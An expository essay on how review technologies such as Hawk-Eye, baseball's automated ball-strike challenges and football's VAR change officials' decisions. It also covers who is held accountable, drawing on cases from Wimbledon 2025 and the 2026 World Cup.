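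With review, officials wrongly called more close balls in and fewer out. Before review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, less than a third of a ball's width. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, which on its own could be chance, and by a clearer 7.7 points among balls 20 to 40 mm inside.

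The likely reason is that one mistake is easier to correct than the other. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. If they call it out and it was in, the call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire then has to apply a standard rather than a rule, judging whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either awards the point or orders a replay. Calling a doubtful ball in avoids an argument over that judgment in front of a crowd that has just seen the officials proved wrong.

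Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a reversal, their close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. The shift was about 9 points larger for each wrong "out" call than for a wrong "in" call. A leading official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in.

However, tournaments were not randomly assigned to use review, and nearly all those without it came earlier, so some other change over those years could have affected the calls. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift shrank by about a third and was no longer distinguishable from chance. The within-match results avoid this problem but have another, because players choose when to challenge. The direction of the shift is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

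The researchers also looked for signs that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye could correct their mistakes, and found none overall. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, with a standard error of 0.8. But on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, officials' mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points under review, from about 32%.

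The next table gives the raw number of mistakes in every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Wrongly "in" | Wrongly "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With review, first call | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Most mistakes therefore survived. Players got about a third of the wrong "in" calls reversed and about a fifth of the wrong "out" calls.

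A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye might have applied these correction rates to the officials' old mistakes and predicted that 10.20 would remain. The actual number was 9.02. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and correcting them has no downside, review was therefore worth about 32% more than the tournament would have calculated. But the prediction would have overstated the benefit if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, because officials were making more wrong "in" calls. In tennis, either mistake loses somebody roughly a point. In a criminal court, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are very different errors, and a review system that made one more embarrassing could push judges towards the other.

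### What 54% measures

In baseball's first full season of challenges, players made 10,557, or 4.35 a game. The system reversed 5,686 of the challenged calls (54%). Players challenge only calls that look wrong to them, so this percentage is not the umpires' overall error rate.

CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* gives the missing figure for the first three weeks of the season. Players challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls and won 54% of those challenges. The system therefore reversed

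0.026 × 0.54 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4% of all calls.

The umpires' error rate is higher than 1.4%, because many mistakes go unchallenged. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) estimates from earlier testing that a further 5.5% of calls were wrong but stood. In 2026, players challenged 26 of every 1,000 calls, and the system reversed 14. If the 5.5% estimate also held that year, another 55 mistakes stood, so umpires would have been wrong about 7% of the time and challenges would have fixed about a fifth of their mistakes. The article concludes that baseball owes its players full automation because the technology exists.

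This count gives every mistake equal weight. The league says it aims to correct the calls that matter most, and a team that saves its challenges for those calls could undo much more than a fifth of the harm.

Teams do not always use their challenges when they matter most. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) compares two first-inning calls, each made with two outs and both challenges available. Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, and a ball would have given him a walk, but he did not challenge and the inning ended. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati challenged the first pitch he saw with nobody on base. He won the challenge and gained a slightly better count.

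A simple model shows when a challenge is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the system reverses the call, *v* the value of a reversal in runs, and *c* the value of the challenge that the team loses if the call was right. Challenging pays if

*pv* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, if *p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*).

The *ABS Metrics Documentation* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, gives a break-even chance of success of 40% for challenging a call worth 0.3 runs. In this model, that makes a challenge worth 0.2 runs. A player would then need to be 80% sure to dispute a call worth 0.05 runs, but only about 17% sure to dispute one worth a whole run.

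*c* falls near the end of a game because few calls remain to save a challenge for. Players should then challenge more often and lose a larger share of their challenges. In the ninth inning, they made more challenges than in any other inning and won 40% of them, compared with 61% in the first three innings. A low success rate can therefore result from sensible decisions about when to challenge.

Umpires' records should be read with the same caution. The system reversed Andy Fletcher on 66% of 121 challenged calls and Jansen Visconti on 42% of 102. An umpire who made very few mistakes, all of them obvious, could have a higher reversal rate than either.

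### When some players are better at objecting

Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Some of this gap probably comes from the stakes, since batters may gamble on a doubtful third strike, but the catcher also has the best view. That view helps only the fielding side, because only the batter can dispute a strike and only the catcher or pitcher can dispute a ball. Batters may partly compensate by challenging more often. MLB (2025) reports that in the spring 2025 trial, the batting side challenged 4.4% of the calls open to it and the fielding side 1.8%.

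Individuals differ much more. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges as a catcher, while Francisco Alvarez of the New York Mets won 47%. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay batted 686 times without challenging a call, so every wrong strike call against him stood. By the league's estimate, challenges gained Cincinnati 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4.

Each team starts with the same two challenges, so the procedure is formally equal. Whether the unequal results are unfair depends on what the contest is supposed to reward. Baseball already rewards judging a pitch in a fraction of a second, and the league's statisticians now measure "challenge skill" as a separate part of a player's value. Teams also know the rules in advance and can practise. A defender of the system could therefore argue that a catcher who spots the umpire's mistakes deserves to benefit from that skill as much as one who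 throws well.

This defence is weaker for the individual player. If two teammates waste the team's challenges in the second inning, a batter who is later called out on a plainly wrong third strike has no remedy, although he did nothing to lose it. According to the guide, players should therefore be careful with a shared resource, which is reasonable in a team game.

The defence fails outside sport. Two people with the same disability should get the same hours of care, even if one is much better at arguing with officials. A rule that took away a claimant's right to appeal after two failed appeals would also most deter people who were unsure of their case, including many who were right. Sport limits challenges mainly to keep the game moving, and a benefits office has better ways to save time.

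### Umpires under review

The new system also changed the calls that nobody challenged. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million ball and strike calls from 2015 to August 2026. They estimated where umpires switched from calling strikes to calling balls, and how sharply. In 2026 the umpires' boundary moved towards the machine's by more than the trend since 2015 would predict. It moved most at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter, where umpires had been calling strikes on pitches well outside. The sharpness of the boundary only continued its earlier trend, which suggests that umpires had moved the line without becoming noticeably better at seeing which side of it a pitch fell on.

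This change hurt pitchers. Before 2026, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of straight fastballs just outside the machine's zone, and in 2026 they did so on 25.0%. The share of those just inside the zone that they called balls stayed at about 15%. The 41.9% is not a true error rate, because the machine's zone became the official one only in 2026. The league introduced the new zone and the challenges together, and for every umpire at once, so the data cannot show how much of the change came from fear of being overruled and how much from learning a new definition.

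Individual reversals had a smaller and briefer effect. After the system turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The opposite correction seemed to shrink the zone, but that result could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues could detect neither effect by the start of the umpire's next game. An umpire who adjusts halfway through a game may become more accurate, but the two teams then play part of the game under different zones.

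They found that before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections generally got a smaller strike zone than other batters, which favoured them. In 2026 the difference shrank considerably, so umpires came closer to treating like cases alike. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls, although the rule makes no such distinction. The machine would remove this bias only from calls that players challenged.

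Umpires may also respond to who can challenge them. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, for evidence that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' calls within a game. If this pressure weakens when a team has used up its challenges, umpires might be less cautious about calls against that team.

### Out of practice

Umpires keep practising under a challenge system because they still judge every pitch, while full automation takes that practice away. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied what happened when minor leagues gave umpires a machine's help calling balls and strikes and later withdrew it. The study compares these umpires with others who never had the machine, across more than 62,000 professional games from 2017 to 2023.

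Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine. When umpires went back to working without it, they were on average 2.0 points less accurate than before they had used it, roughly the gap between a median umpire and one in the bottom 5%. The decline was largest among the most skilled umpires. After a full season with the machine, umpires were 3.6 points less accurate in their first game without it, and still about 1 point less accurate at the end of the following season.

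Lack of practice probably explains only part of this. After the pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, umpires who had not worked for a year returned only about 0.8 points less accurate. Cho suggests that advanced technology may also reduce the incentive to maintain a skill. The loss of skill matters mostly when the machine fails and a person has to make the call.

### The switch on Centre Court

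Tennis has mostly dropped player challenges. By 2025 every event on the men's ATP Tour used fully automated line calling, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). Wimbledon adopted it that year and stopped using line judges. ABC News' *Wimbledon tennis tournament replaces line judges with technology in break with tradition* reports that the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said it was "seeking maximum accuracy". Players could no longer challenge a line call. The chair umpire remained, to step in if the system failed to make a call.

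The system failed on the first Sunday, in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. The BBC's *'Human error'* reports that Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning a game late in the first set when Kartal hit a backhand long. The system made no "out" call, and Pavlyuchenkova stopped. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play, made a telephone call and announced that the system had been unable to track the point. He ordered a replay, which Kartal won. She went on to take the game, but Pavlyuchenkova later won the match.

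The organisers found that someone had switched off tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game, and the system had missed three balls in that time. Helwerth did not know the tracking was off, but he had called two of the three balls himself.

Under the rules, if the system makes no call, the chair umpire must make it, and the players replay the point only if the umpire cannot tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he should have given her the point, and with it the game. She thought he had probably been too scared to make such a big decision. An umpire who hears the machine call nearly every ball may well hesitate to call a ball out when the machine has not.

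The same mistake would have done less damage under the old arrangement. With Hawk-Eye off, the players could not have challenged calls, but a line judge would still have been watching the baseline.

The club apologised, and Bolton declined to say who had made the mistake, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025). The BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025) reports that the club then removed operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking by hand. This prevents the same accident, but operators may now find it harder to stop a system that has started making false calls. The change also did not prevent a different error two days after Pavlyuchenkova's match, which forced a replay in the quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov (RNZ, 2025).

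For 2026 Wimbledon added video review on six courts, with no limit on requests. According to India TV's *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology from 2026 season*, the club said it did so because of feedback on the electronic line calling. But the new review covers the chair umpire's judgement calls, such as whether the ball bounced twice or a player touched the net, and is separate from the line-calling system. It would not have helped Pavlyuchenkova, who complained about a ball that landed out.

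## Accountability and the video assistant referee

After someone switched off the ball tracking on Centre Court, Wimbledon apologised, altered the equipment and declined to say who had done it. Whether that was enough depends on what accountability requires. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described it in 2007 as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Four questions therefore test any claim that somebody is accountable for a decision:

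- Who has to answer for it?
- To whom?
- For what?
- With what consequence?

The club publicly explained its failure to keep the system running, and the main consequence was a change to the equipment. Its explanation did not cover the umpire's separate decision to order a replay, and Pavlyuchenkova did not get her point back.

Accountability differs from contestability, under which a successful challenge changes the verdict. Accountability concerns the people behind the verdict and may come too late to change it. In football it nearly always does, because in principle a wrong decision involving the VAR does not invalidate a match.

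### Blame that falls on nobody, or on the nearest person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that goes on learning behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

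A common reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice, much as the owner of an unpredictable dog answers for a bite. This justifies compensation better than blame, since an owner who took every reasonable precaution may have to pay without having done anything wrong. But an institution can also decide in advance who must explain a machine's mistakes, so that someone is accountable for them even if nobody is to blame.

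Machine learning plays a small part in the VAR system, which consists mostly of people reviewing video, apart from the offside software and the sensor in the ball. A single decision may involve the referee, an assistant referee, the VAR, the VAR's own assistant and a replay operator, along with whoever supplied the technology and wrote the rules. Accountability is difficult because each of them can truthfully say that someone else was partly responsible.

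The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over at once. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

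A football referee may fit this role, since the crowd can see the referee but not the VAR. However, Elish's idea applies only if the referee also has little control, which depends on how a review works.

### From the whistle to the final decision

IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. **Original decision.** The referee decides as if there were no VAR. Letting play continue counts as a decision, but waiting for the VAR to decide is not allowed. IFAB thinks it would make officials indecisive and leave them in trouble if the technology failed.
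2. **Check.** The VAR looks at footage of every possible goal, penalty and red card without anyone asking. If nothing seems badly wrong, the VAR usually says nothing, which officials call a silent check.
3. **Recommendation.** If the check shows a probable "clear and obvious error" or "serious missed incident", the VAR tells the referee, who alone can start a review.
4. **Review.** On a question of fact, such as where a foul happened, the referee can usually rely on the VAR's description. On a question of judgement, the referee should watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch. The VAR selects the angle and speed, though the referee can ask for others.
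5. **Final decision.** The referee makes it, and the original call stands unless the replay clearly shows that it was a clear and obvious error.

IFAB sets no time limit on reviews because it ranks accuracy above speed. Once play has stopped and restarted, however, the referee can review only mistaken identity and a few offences that might bring a red card, such as violent conduct.

Until 2026, the VAR could help with decisions about goals, penalties, direct red cards, and cards shown to the wrong player of the offending team. It could not review whether a player sent off for two yellow cards had deserved the second. CNA's *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* describes a match in February 2026 in which a Juventus player received his second yellow card after minimal contact with an Inter Milan player, who had exaggerated it, and the VAR was not allowed to intervene.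 For 2026/27, IFAB made a red card reviewable if it results from a clearly wrong second yellow. Competitions may also let the VAR correct a corner kick that was obviously wrongly awarded, if this does not delay the restart.

The other main change extended "mistaken identity" to cases in which the referee books a player for an offence that someone on the other team committed. Robson describes its use in Switzerland's World Cup quarter-final against Argentina. The referee, João Pinheiro, booked Argentina's Leandro Paredes for fouling Breel Embolo. After a review, he decided that Embolo had dived and sent him off with a second yellow card. Switzerland had equalised five minutes earlier and lost 3–1 after extra time.

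The new rule fits this case awkwardly. Tripping an opponent and pretending to have been tripped are different offences, so Paredes and Embolo were not two suspects for one offence. The VAR also has no general power to recommend a second yellow card that the referee failed to give. The rule applied only because Pinheiro had wrongly booked Paredes. If he had made the smaller mistake of only awarding the free kick, the VAR could not have recommended Embolo's second yellow card. Switzerland's coach, Murat Yakin, accepted that the original decision was wrong but said that the rule had "destroyed our game".

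### Fresh review for facts, deference for judgements

Zglinski found that officials apply the "clear and obvious" test only to standards, although it formally covers every reviewable decision. The VAR corrects any mistake, however small, about whether an attacker was offside or a foul took place inside the penalty area. This is fresh review, which the Premier League openly adopted for factual decisions.

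Treating facts and judgements differently makes sense because the VAR has a better view than the referee but no better judgement. Zglinski's example is a match between Norwich and Manchester United in October 2019, in which the United forward Daniel James and a Norwich defender leaned into each other and both fell. The referee gave nothing, the VAR advised a penalty, and many people thought the review had changed a correct decision into an incorrect one. If both calls were defensible, the review only replaced one official's opinion with another's.

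Judgements often rest on facts, however. When Manchester City played Shakhtar Donetsk in the 2019/20 Champions League, the referee gave a penalty for contact that had not happened. A VAR can correct such an error without judging how much contact is too much. The Premier League's *VAR* describes a procedure in which the referee tells the VAR what he saw, and the VAR can recommend changing the decision if the footage does not match. The footage can show that a referee was wrong to say the defender touched the ball, but not that he was wrong to consider a light push fair if he described it accurately. One weakness of this procedure is that a vague account gives the VAR little to contradict.

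Some errors of judgement are bad enough to correct even when the referee saw everything, so "clear and obvious" needs a definition. Refsplaining, in *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, describes an early attempt in which officials let the referee's decision stand if 20% of them thought it was correct. The figure is reasonable, but a VAR cannot poll other referees during a match and has to guess how they would vote.

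The threshold also changes how referees behave. In the Bundesliga's first season with VAR, according to Zglinski, a leaked message showed that the German football association had told referees to ask the VAR for help whenever they were in doubt. Reviews increased, and some reasonable decisions were overturned. After protests, the association went back to the "clear and obvious" standard, which led to fewer interventions and greater satisfaction. Zglinski accepts that a lower threshold may suit a league with a history of corruption, because a second opinion makes it harder for one referee to fix a match.

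### What 98.3% leaves out

In a study of 2,195 matches from 2016/17 and 2017/18, partly funded by IFAB, referees' accuracy was 92.1% before the VAR intervened and 98.3% afterwards, which meant that the interventions removed more than three quarters of the errors. VARs made 9,732 checks, or between four and five a match, and about 8% of them led to a review. Of the 795 reviews, 534 took place at the monitor and lasted about a minute, while the rest relied on the VAR's description and took about 15 seconds.

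The 92.1% is the accuracy of referees' first decisions in matches with a VAR, so the study does not show how accurate they would have been without one. Tennis officials changed their calls when they knew a machine could overrule them, and referees may do the same.

The study also left out the decisions that cause the most argument. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, explain that the researchers had five to ten referees judge incidents and omitted the "grey zone" incidents on which the referees did not all agree. The 98.3% figure therefore applies only to incidents on which the referees all agreed, and the study cannot show whether VAR improves decisions about borderline fouls.

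*Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* reports similar results from an earlier analysis of 804 trial matches, in which accuracy rose from 93% to 98.9%. No review took place in 68.8% of the matches, and the VAR had a decisive effect on the outcome in 8%. IFAB made VAR a permanent part of the Laws in March 2018, after these results. The trials took place in the same period, so the two sets of matches may well overlap, in which case they are not independent evidence.

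### Four times slower

Replay speed can also influence the referee's decision at the monitor. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 88 elite referees punished tackles more severely when the clips were slowed to a quarter of normal speed. The referees chose the same card as an expert panel for 63% of the slow clips and 61% of the normal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

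Slow motion could make referees harsher but no less accurate because it replaced one kind of mistake with another. The researchers' statistical model gives the following chances for an average referee judging a typical tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card.

| Referee's decision | Normal speed | Slow motion |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 13% | 6% |
| Yellow card | 81% | 81% |
| Red card | 6% | 13% |

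Spitz and colleagues suggest that a slowed tackle looks more deliberate because the player seems to have had more time to think. They recommend normal speed for judging how dangerous a tackle was. IFAB's protocol now takes a similar approach, generally reserving slow motion for facts such as the point of contact. The experiment probably overstates the effect on a real review, because each referee saw each clip only once, at one speed. Earlier research on video evidence in court found that showing people both speeds reduces the bias.

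### Does the referee still decide?

Referees who go to the monitor usually agree with the VAR. The Premier League figure in the table comes from Walker and colleagues, who examined reports of 1,520 matches, and the other figures come from Zglinski.

| Competition | Decisions changed after review |
|---|---|
| Bundesliga, 2017/18 | 96% |
| Portugal's top league, early seasons | 68% |
| 2018 World Cup | 82% |
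| Premier League, 2021/22 to 2024/25 | 95% |

Premier League referees went to the monitor 250 times in those four seasons, about once every six matches. In five cases they had not seen the incident, so they had no decision to change. In the other 245 they changed their decision 233 times and kept it 12 times.

High rates like these could mean that referees defer to the VAR or that VARs are good at selecting real errors, and the rate alone cannot show which. Suppose referees always accept correct advice. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are correct and *b* the share of incorrect ones that referees accept anyway. The reversal rate is then

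*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If referees accept every correct recommendation and 95% of recommendations are correct, a reversal rate of 95.1% means that they also accept 2% of the incorrect ones. If 90% are correct, they accept 51% of the incorrect ones, and if 80% are correct, 76%. The reversal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether referees catch nearly all of the VAR's mistakes or miss most of them.

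Some evidence suggests that referees defer to the video assistant. The Bundesliga's 96% comes from the season in which referees sought help even when they were only in doubt. This looser threshold should have led to more monitor reviews of defensible decisions, and referees who judged independently should have upheld more of them. However, referees who are already in doubt are also easier to persuade.

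Evidence from the Netherlands points more towards selection. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2024) studied 531 matches in the top Dutch league. Less experienced VARs recommended more reviews, and referees more often kept their original decisions afterwards, so Dutch referees did not accept whatever the VAR recommended. Ten years' less experience was associated with about 0.27 more VAR interventions a match and 0.22 more confirmed decisions. If both figures are counts per match, as they seem to be, roughly four in five of the extra interventions left the original decision unchanged.

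Even this result has two possible explanations. Inexperienced VARs may pick worse cases, as Garretsen and colleagues think, or referees may find it easier to say no to a junior colleague. The researchers found no effect from the difference in rank between the two officials, which makes the second explanation less convincing. Many of the matches also took place in empty stadiums during the pandemic, so the referees faced less crowd pressure than usual.

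Walker and colleagues noticed that nine of the 12 decisions that Premier League referees kept concerned the home team, and they suggested moving the monitor into the tunnel, away from home supporters. Twelve cases are too few to support this suggestion. Home teams were involved in 60% of all reviews, so nine or more out of 12 would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

A better test would show referees recommendations that a panel had judged wrong, without telling them about the panel's judgment. No league could do this in a real match, but a league could do it in training, with crowd noise and a colleague's voice in the referee's ear.

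A referee who can refuse a VAR's recommendation, and sometimes does, still decides in one sense. But if a recommendation leads to a reversal 19 times in 20, the VAR largely settles the outcome by making it. The VAR settles the outcome just as much by staying silent, as happened in 92% of the checks in the 2021 study. A procedure that holds only the referee to account therefore leaves out the VAR, whose choice usually matters more.

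### Four decisions at the 2026 World Cup

#### Egypt's cancelled goal

Egypt led Argentina 1–0 in the round of 16 when Mostafa Ziko scored what looked like a second. The referee, François Letexier, went to the monitor and cancelled the goal because Marwan Attia had trodden on Lisandro Martínez's foot at the other end of the pitch. Ziko scored again nine minutes later, but Argentina won 3–2.

Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's chief refereeing officer, defended the decision two days later in FIFA's *We are not influenced by anyone* (2026). His argument can be set out in steps:

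1. Treading on an opponent's foot is a foul, and Attia clearly trod on Martínez's.
2. The VAR checks the whole of the attack that leads to a goal, with no limit of time or distance.
3. If the referee did not see a foul, the VAR can intervene whether or not the foul is "obvious".
4. Therefore the VAR was right to recommend a review.

The second step follows the protocol, which lets officials review how the attacking team won the ball. Critics can object to that rule, but Collina did not invent it to help Argentina. The third step is more original. The VAR is meant to defer to the referee's judgement, but a referee who never saw the contact has made no judgement about it. On this view, the VAR did not replace Letexier's opinion, because he formed it only at the monitor.

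Graham Scott, a former Premier League referee quoted in Hindustan Times' *Why Egypt have every reason to feel robbed*, called the contact normal and the intervention "a massive overreach of the VAR's role". The protocol gives him some support because it refers to a "serious missed incident", whereas Collina's version drops "serious". Without that limit, the VAR would have to search every attack for any contact the referee missed, and the fouls that referees miss are often slight. Collina has also said, according to CNA, that the VAR should adjust to how much contact the referee is allowing in that match, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "a foul is a foul".

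Scott has the stronger argument about the threshold, at least if the contact was as slight as he thinks. Collina is right that the usual reason for deferring to the referee doesn't apply when the referee didn't see the contact, but the protocol still requires the missed incident to be serious.

On the four questions, Collina answered for the officials who had made the decision, and did so on his employer's website. WHYY's *Egypt complains officials were biased in World Cup loss to Argentina* (2026) reports that the Egyptian federation complained of unfair and biased officiating, and that Egypt's coach said the football establishment favoured Argentina and Lionel Messi. Collina replied that nobody could question the officials' integrity and that such allegations could lead to threats against them and their families. He was right to object to accusations made without evidence. But a forum cannot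 hold officials to account for their integrity if nobody may raise the question there, and Egypt had no body to which it could put the question and get an answer.

Letexier is a partial example of Elish's crumple zone. He was publicly associated with a review someone else had begun, using footage someone else had chosen. Unlike the Air France pilots, he had time to look and the power to say no. A referee who has to act on a spike in a graph of data from the ball, as in Croatia's match, has much less to judge for himself.

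#### Norway's cancelled goal

With the score at 1–1 in the quarter-final against England, Torbjørn Heggem scored for Norway after a corner. Replays showed that Erling Haaland had pushed Elliot Anderson to the ground before the corner was taken. The officials cancelled the goal and had the corner retaken, and Norway lost 2–1 after extra time.

The push was fairly clear, but it was harder to decide whether the VAR could review it, since the ball was not yet in play. Football365's *More VAR, fewer tactical timeouts and advert breaks among law changes* lists the power to review such fouls among the changes for the World Cup and explains that it closed a loophole, which had let attackers push defenders over before a corner with little risk of losing the goal. Western News attributes the power to a World Cup clarification, under which the foul must directly affect the goal. IFAB's summary of its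 2026/27 law changes does not mention it. A power to cancel goals should be in the protocol, because officials can properly answer to teams only for rules that the teams can find.

In Western News, Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou also ask why the review seemed to begin with the push, when Anderson and Haaland had already been jostling. They propose that a review should start early enough to include any interaction that could change people's view of the offence, who was responsible or what should follow. By that test, the officials should at least have looked at the jostling. They may have done so and thought it irrelevant, but nobody watching could have known.

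#### The outage in Santa Clara

FIFA failed to show whether Remo Freuler was offside before Switzerland's penalty against Qatar. In a statement reproduced by Sports Illustrated, it said that an outage had stopped only the animated graphic and that the VAR had checked the offside in the normal way. If so, the officials' decision may have been sound and should be judged separately from the technical failure to display it.

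FIFA could have explained this within minutes. It waited several hours and then published images with hand-drawn lines, according to Mint's *The World Cup’s controversial tech-assisted referee decisions presage a rise in techno-cynicism*. Viewers who had learned to trust an automatic image now had to trust whoever had drawn the lines, whom FIFA's statement did not name.

Elish's idea works in reverse here, because the blame fell on the machine. "A brief technical outage" explains why there was no graphic, but people decided how long to withhold the other evidence. There was also no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because nothing unpredictable or self-taught was involved, and FIFA ran the tournament, chose the system and controlled the pictures.

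#### Balogun's suspended ban

The fourth case concerned a player's ban, not a disputed measurement. The United States forward Folarin Balogun was sent off, which brings an automatic one-match ban, but FIFA suspended it so that he could play in the next match. CNA reports that FIFA gave no clear explanation and acted after President Donald Trump intervened. Goal's *Dewan FIFA memblokir perubahan aturan setelah skandal Piala Dunia yang ganjil* says that a phone call from Trump to FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, may have prompted the decision. Other countries have since asked for similar treatment.

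An automatic ban is a rule, but suspending it for one player turned it into a standard after the event, and FIFA did not say what the standard was. The complaint would be much weaker if the outcome had come from a long-standing power that FIFA explained and offered to every team.

Collina said that nobody could influence FIFA's referees, "not even" Infantino. That may be true, but it doesn't resolve the Balogun case, because a referee's independence covers only the red card, and others decide what happens to the ban. Giving every on-field decision to a machine that nobody could influence would not solve this problem.

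In this case there was at least a forum, the FIFA Council, which oversees the organisation's strategy. In October 2026 the council rejected a proposal that would have prevented anyone from cancelling an automatic one-match ban, according to Goal. It may have had good reasons, such as keeping a way to correct a mistaken red card, but FIFA remains free to cancel such a ban again.

### Announcements, recordings and panels

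The protocol allows competitions to have the referee announce a decision to the stadium after a review and briefly explain it, and the Premier League began doing this in 2025/26. The announcement does not let anyone question the explanation, and it may not even make the result clear. Darko's *This is scripted* (2026) reports that after Letexier's announcement, many supporters understood the decision only when Egypt's score on the scoreboard changed from 2 to 1.

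Another drawback of announcements is that only the referee speaks. The audience hears one person explain a decision that began in a video room, which strengthens the impression that the referee alone is responsible. If the VAR gave the reason for the recommendation and the referee gave the reason for accepting it, the announcement would reflect how the two officials share the work.

A recording of the conversation between the referee and the video assistant shows this division directly. The Premier League's *What VAR cannot do / Threshold for intervention* (2024) rules out live access to the conversation, and IFAB's 2026/27 Laws forbid competitions to broadcast it from referees' new body cameras. Keeping it private during play is defensible because officials who know that millions are listening may hesitate to admit doubt, but this reason is weaker once the match is over.

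A recording helped show what had gone wrong after Tottenham played Liverpool in September 2023. An assistant referee wrongly flagged Liverpool's Luis Díaz offside as he scored. The VAR saw that Díaz was onside but thought the referee had given the goal, and so told the referee that the check was complete. The officials in the video room realised their mistake seconds after play restarted, when the protocol no longer allowed a correction. England's refereeing body later released the audio, which showed that the error came from miscommunication and had nothing to do with the offside lines. It also moved the blame away from the referee, who had relied on what he heard. Two video officials lost their next assignments, but Liverpool's 2–1 defeat stood.

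That release answered all four questions better than anything FIFA published in 2026. But it was voluntary, and a body that chooses which recordings to release can withhold the embarrassing ones. A fixed rule, such as publishing the audio of every review within a few days, would remove that choice, though it would need to cover the silent checks too.

Review panels come closer to a forum in Bovens's sense. After each round of Premier League matches, a panel of five votes on whether the referee and the VAR got the main incidents right. Three members are former players or coaches, and the other two represent the league and the refereeing body. The panel found no VAR error in Florian Wirtz's goal at Fulham. Its votes give supporters a running count of mistakes that does not come from the match officials. But the panel cannot change a result, and its majority view on a borderline foul is, like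 the VAR's decision, an opinion rather than a measurement.

As a less demanding option, Schneider and Zhou suggest that FIFA publish a note after the match on each consequential review or check. It would give the time and distance between the incident and the goal, and the threshold the officials applied. For Egypt's goal, FIFA would have had to state whether the VAR considered the tread a clear error, a serious missed incident or merely a foul that Letexier had not seen. Collina did not settle this in his interview. FIFA would also have had to explain why there was no monitor review of Mohamed Salah's late fall in the penalty area.

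It is harder to decide what should happen when an official's explanation is unsatisfactory. Replaying matches would make every result provisional, and officials who lose work over each mistake may protect themselves, for instance by sending every doubtful incident to the monitor. Zglinski notes that the English refereeing body already demotes inconsistent referees. Misconduct is different from error, and CNA mentions one VAR suspended for match-fixing and another caught looking at betting sites during a game. When the protocol or the technology is at fault, the right response is to change the rule or the equipment, because punishing an official would create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

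The video assistant referee (VAR) protocol may change. In *Circular 32*, IFAB, football's lawmaking body, agreed to review the protocol ten years after its introduction, to make the system more efficient and fairer. According to the Egyptian newspaper فيتو's *الاتحادات الأوروبية تتفق مع يويفا وإيفاب على تقليص تدخل الـ VAR* (2026), Europe's 55 national associations agreed in July 2026 with UEFA, the European governing body, and IFAB to limit the VAR to clear errors that affect the match. ElDesmarque's *IFAB estudia posibles modificaciones de las Reglas de Juego* (2026) reports that by late October IFAB had not decided on any specific changes and planned to study data and opinions from across the game.

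A stricter threshold for intervention would probably have let Egypt's goal stand. VARs would also stay silent about more of the possible fouls they notice, which would strengthen the case for publishing the reasons behind silent checks.
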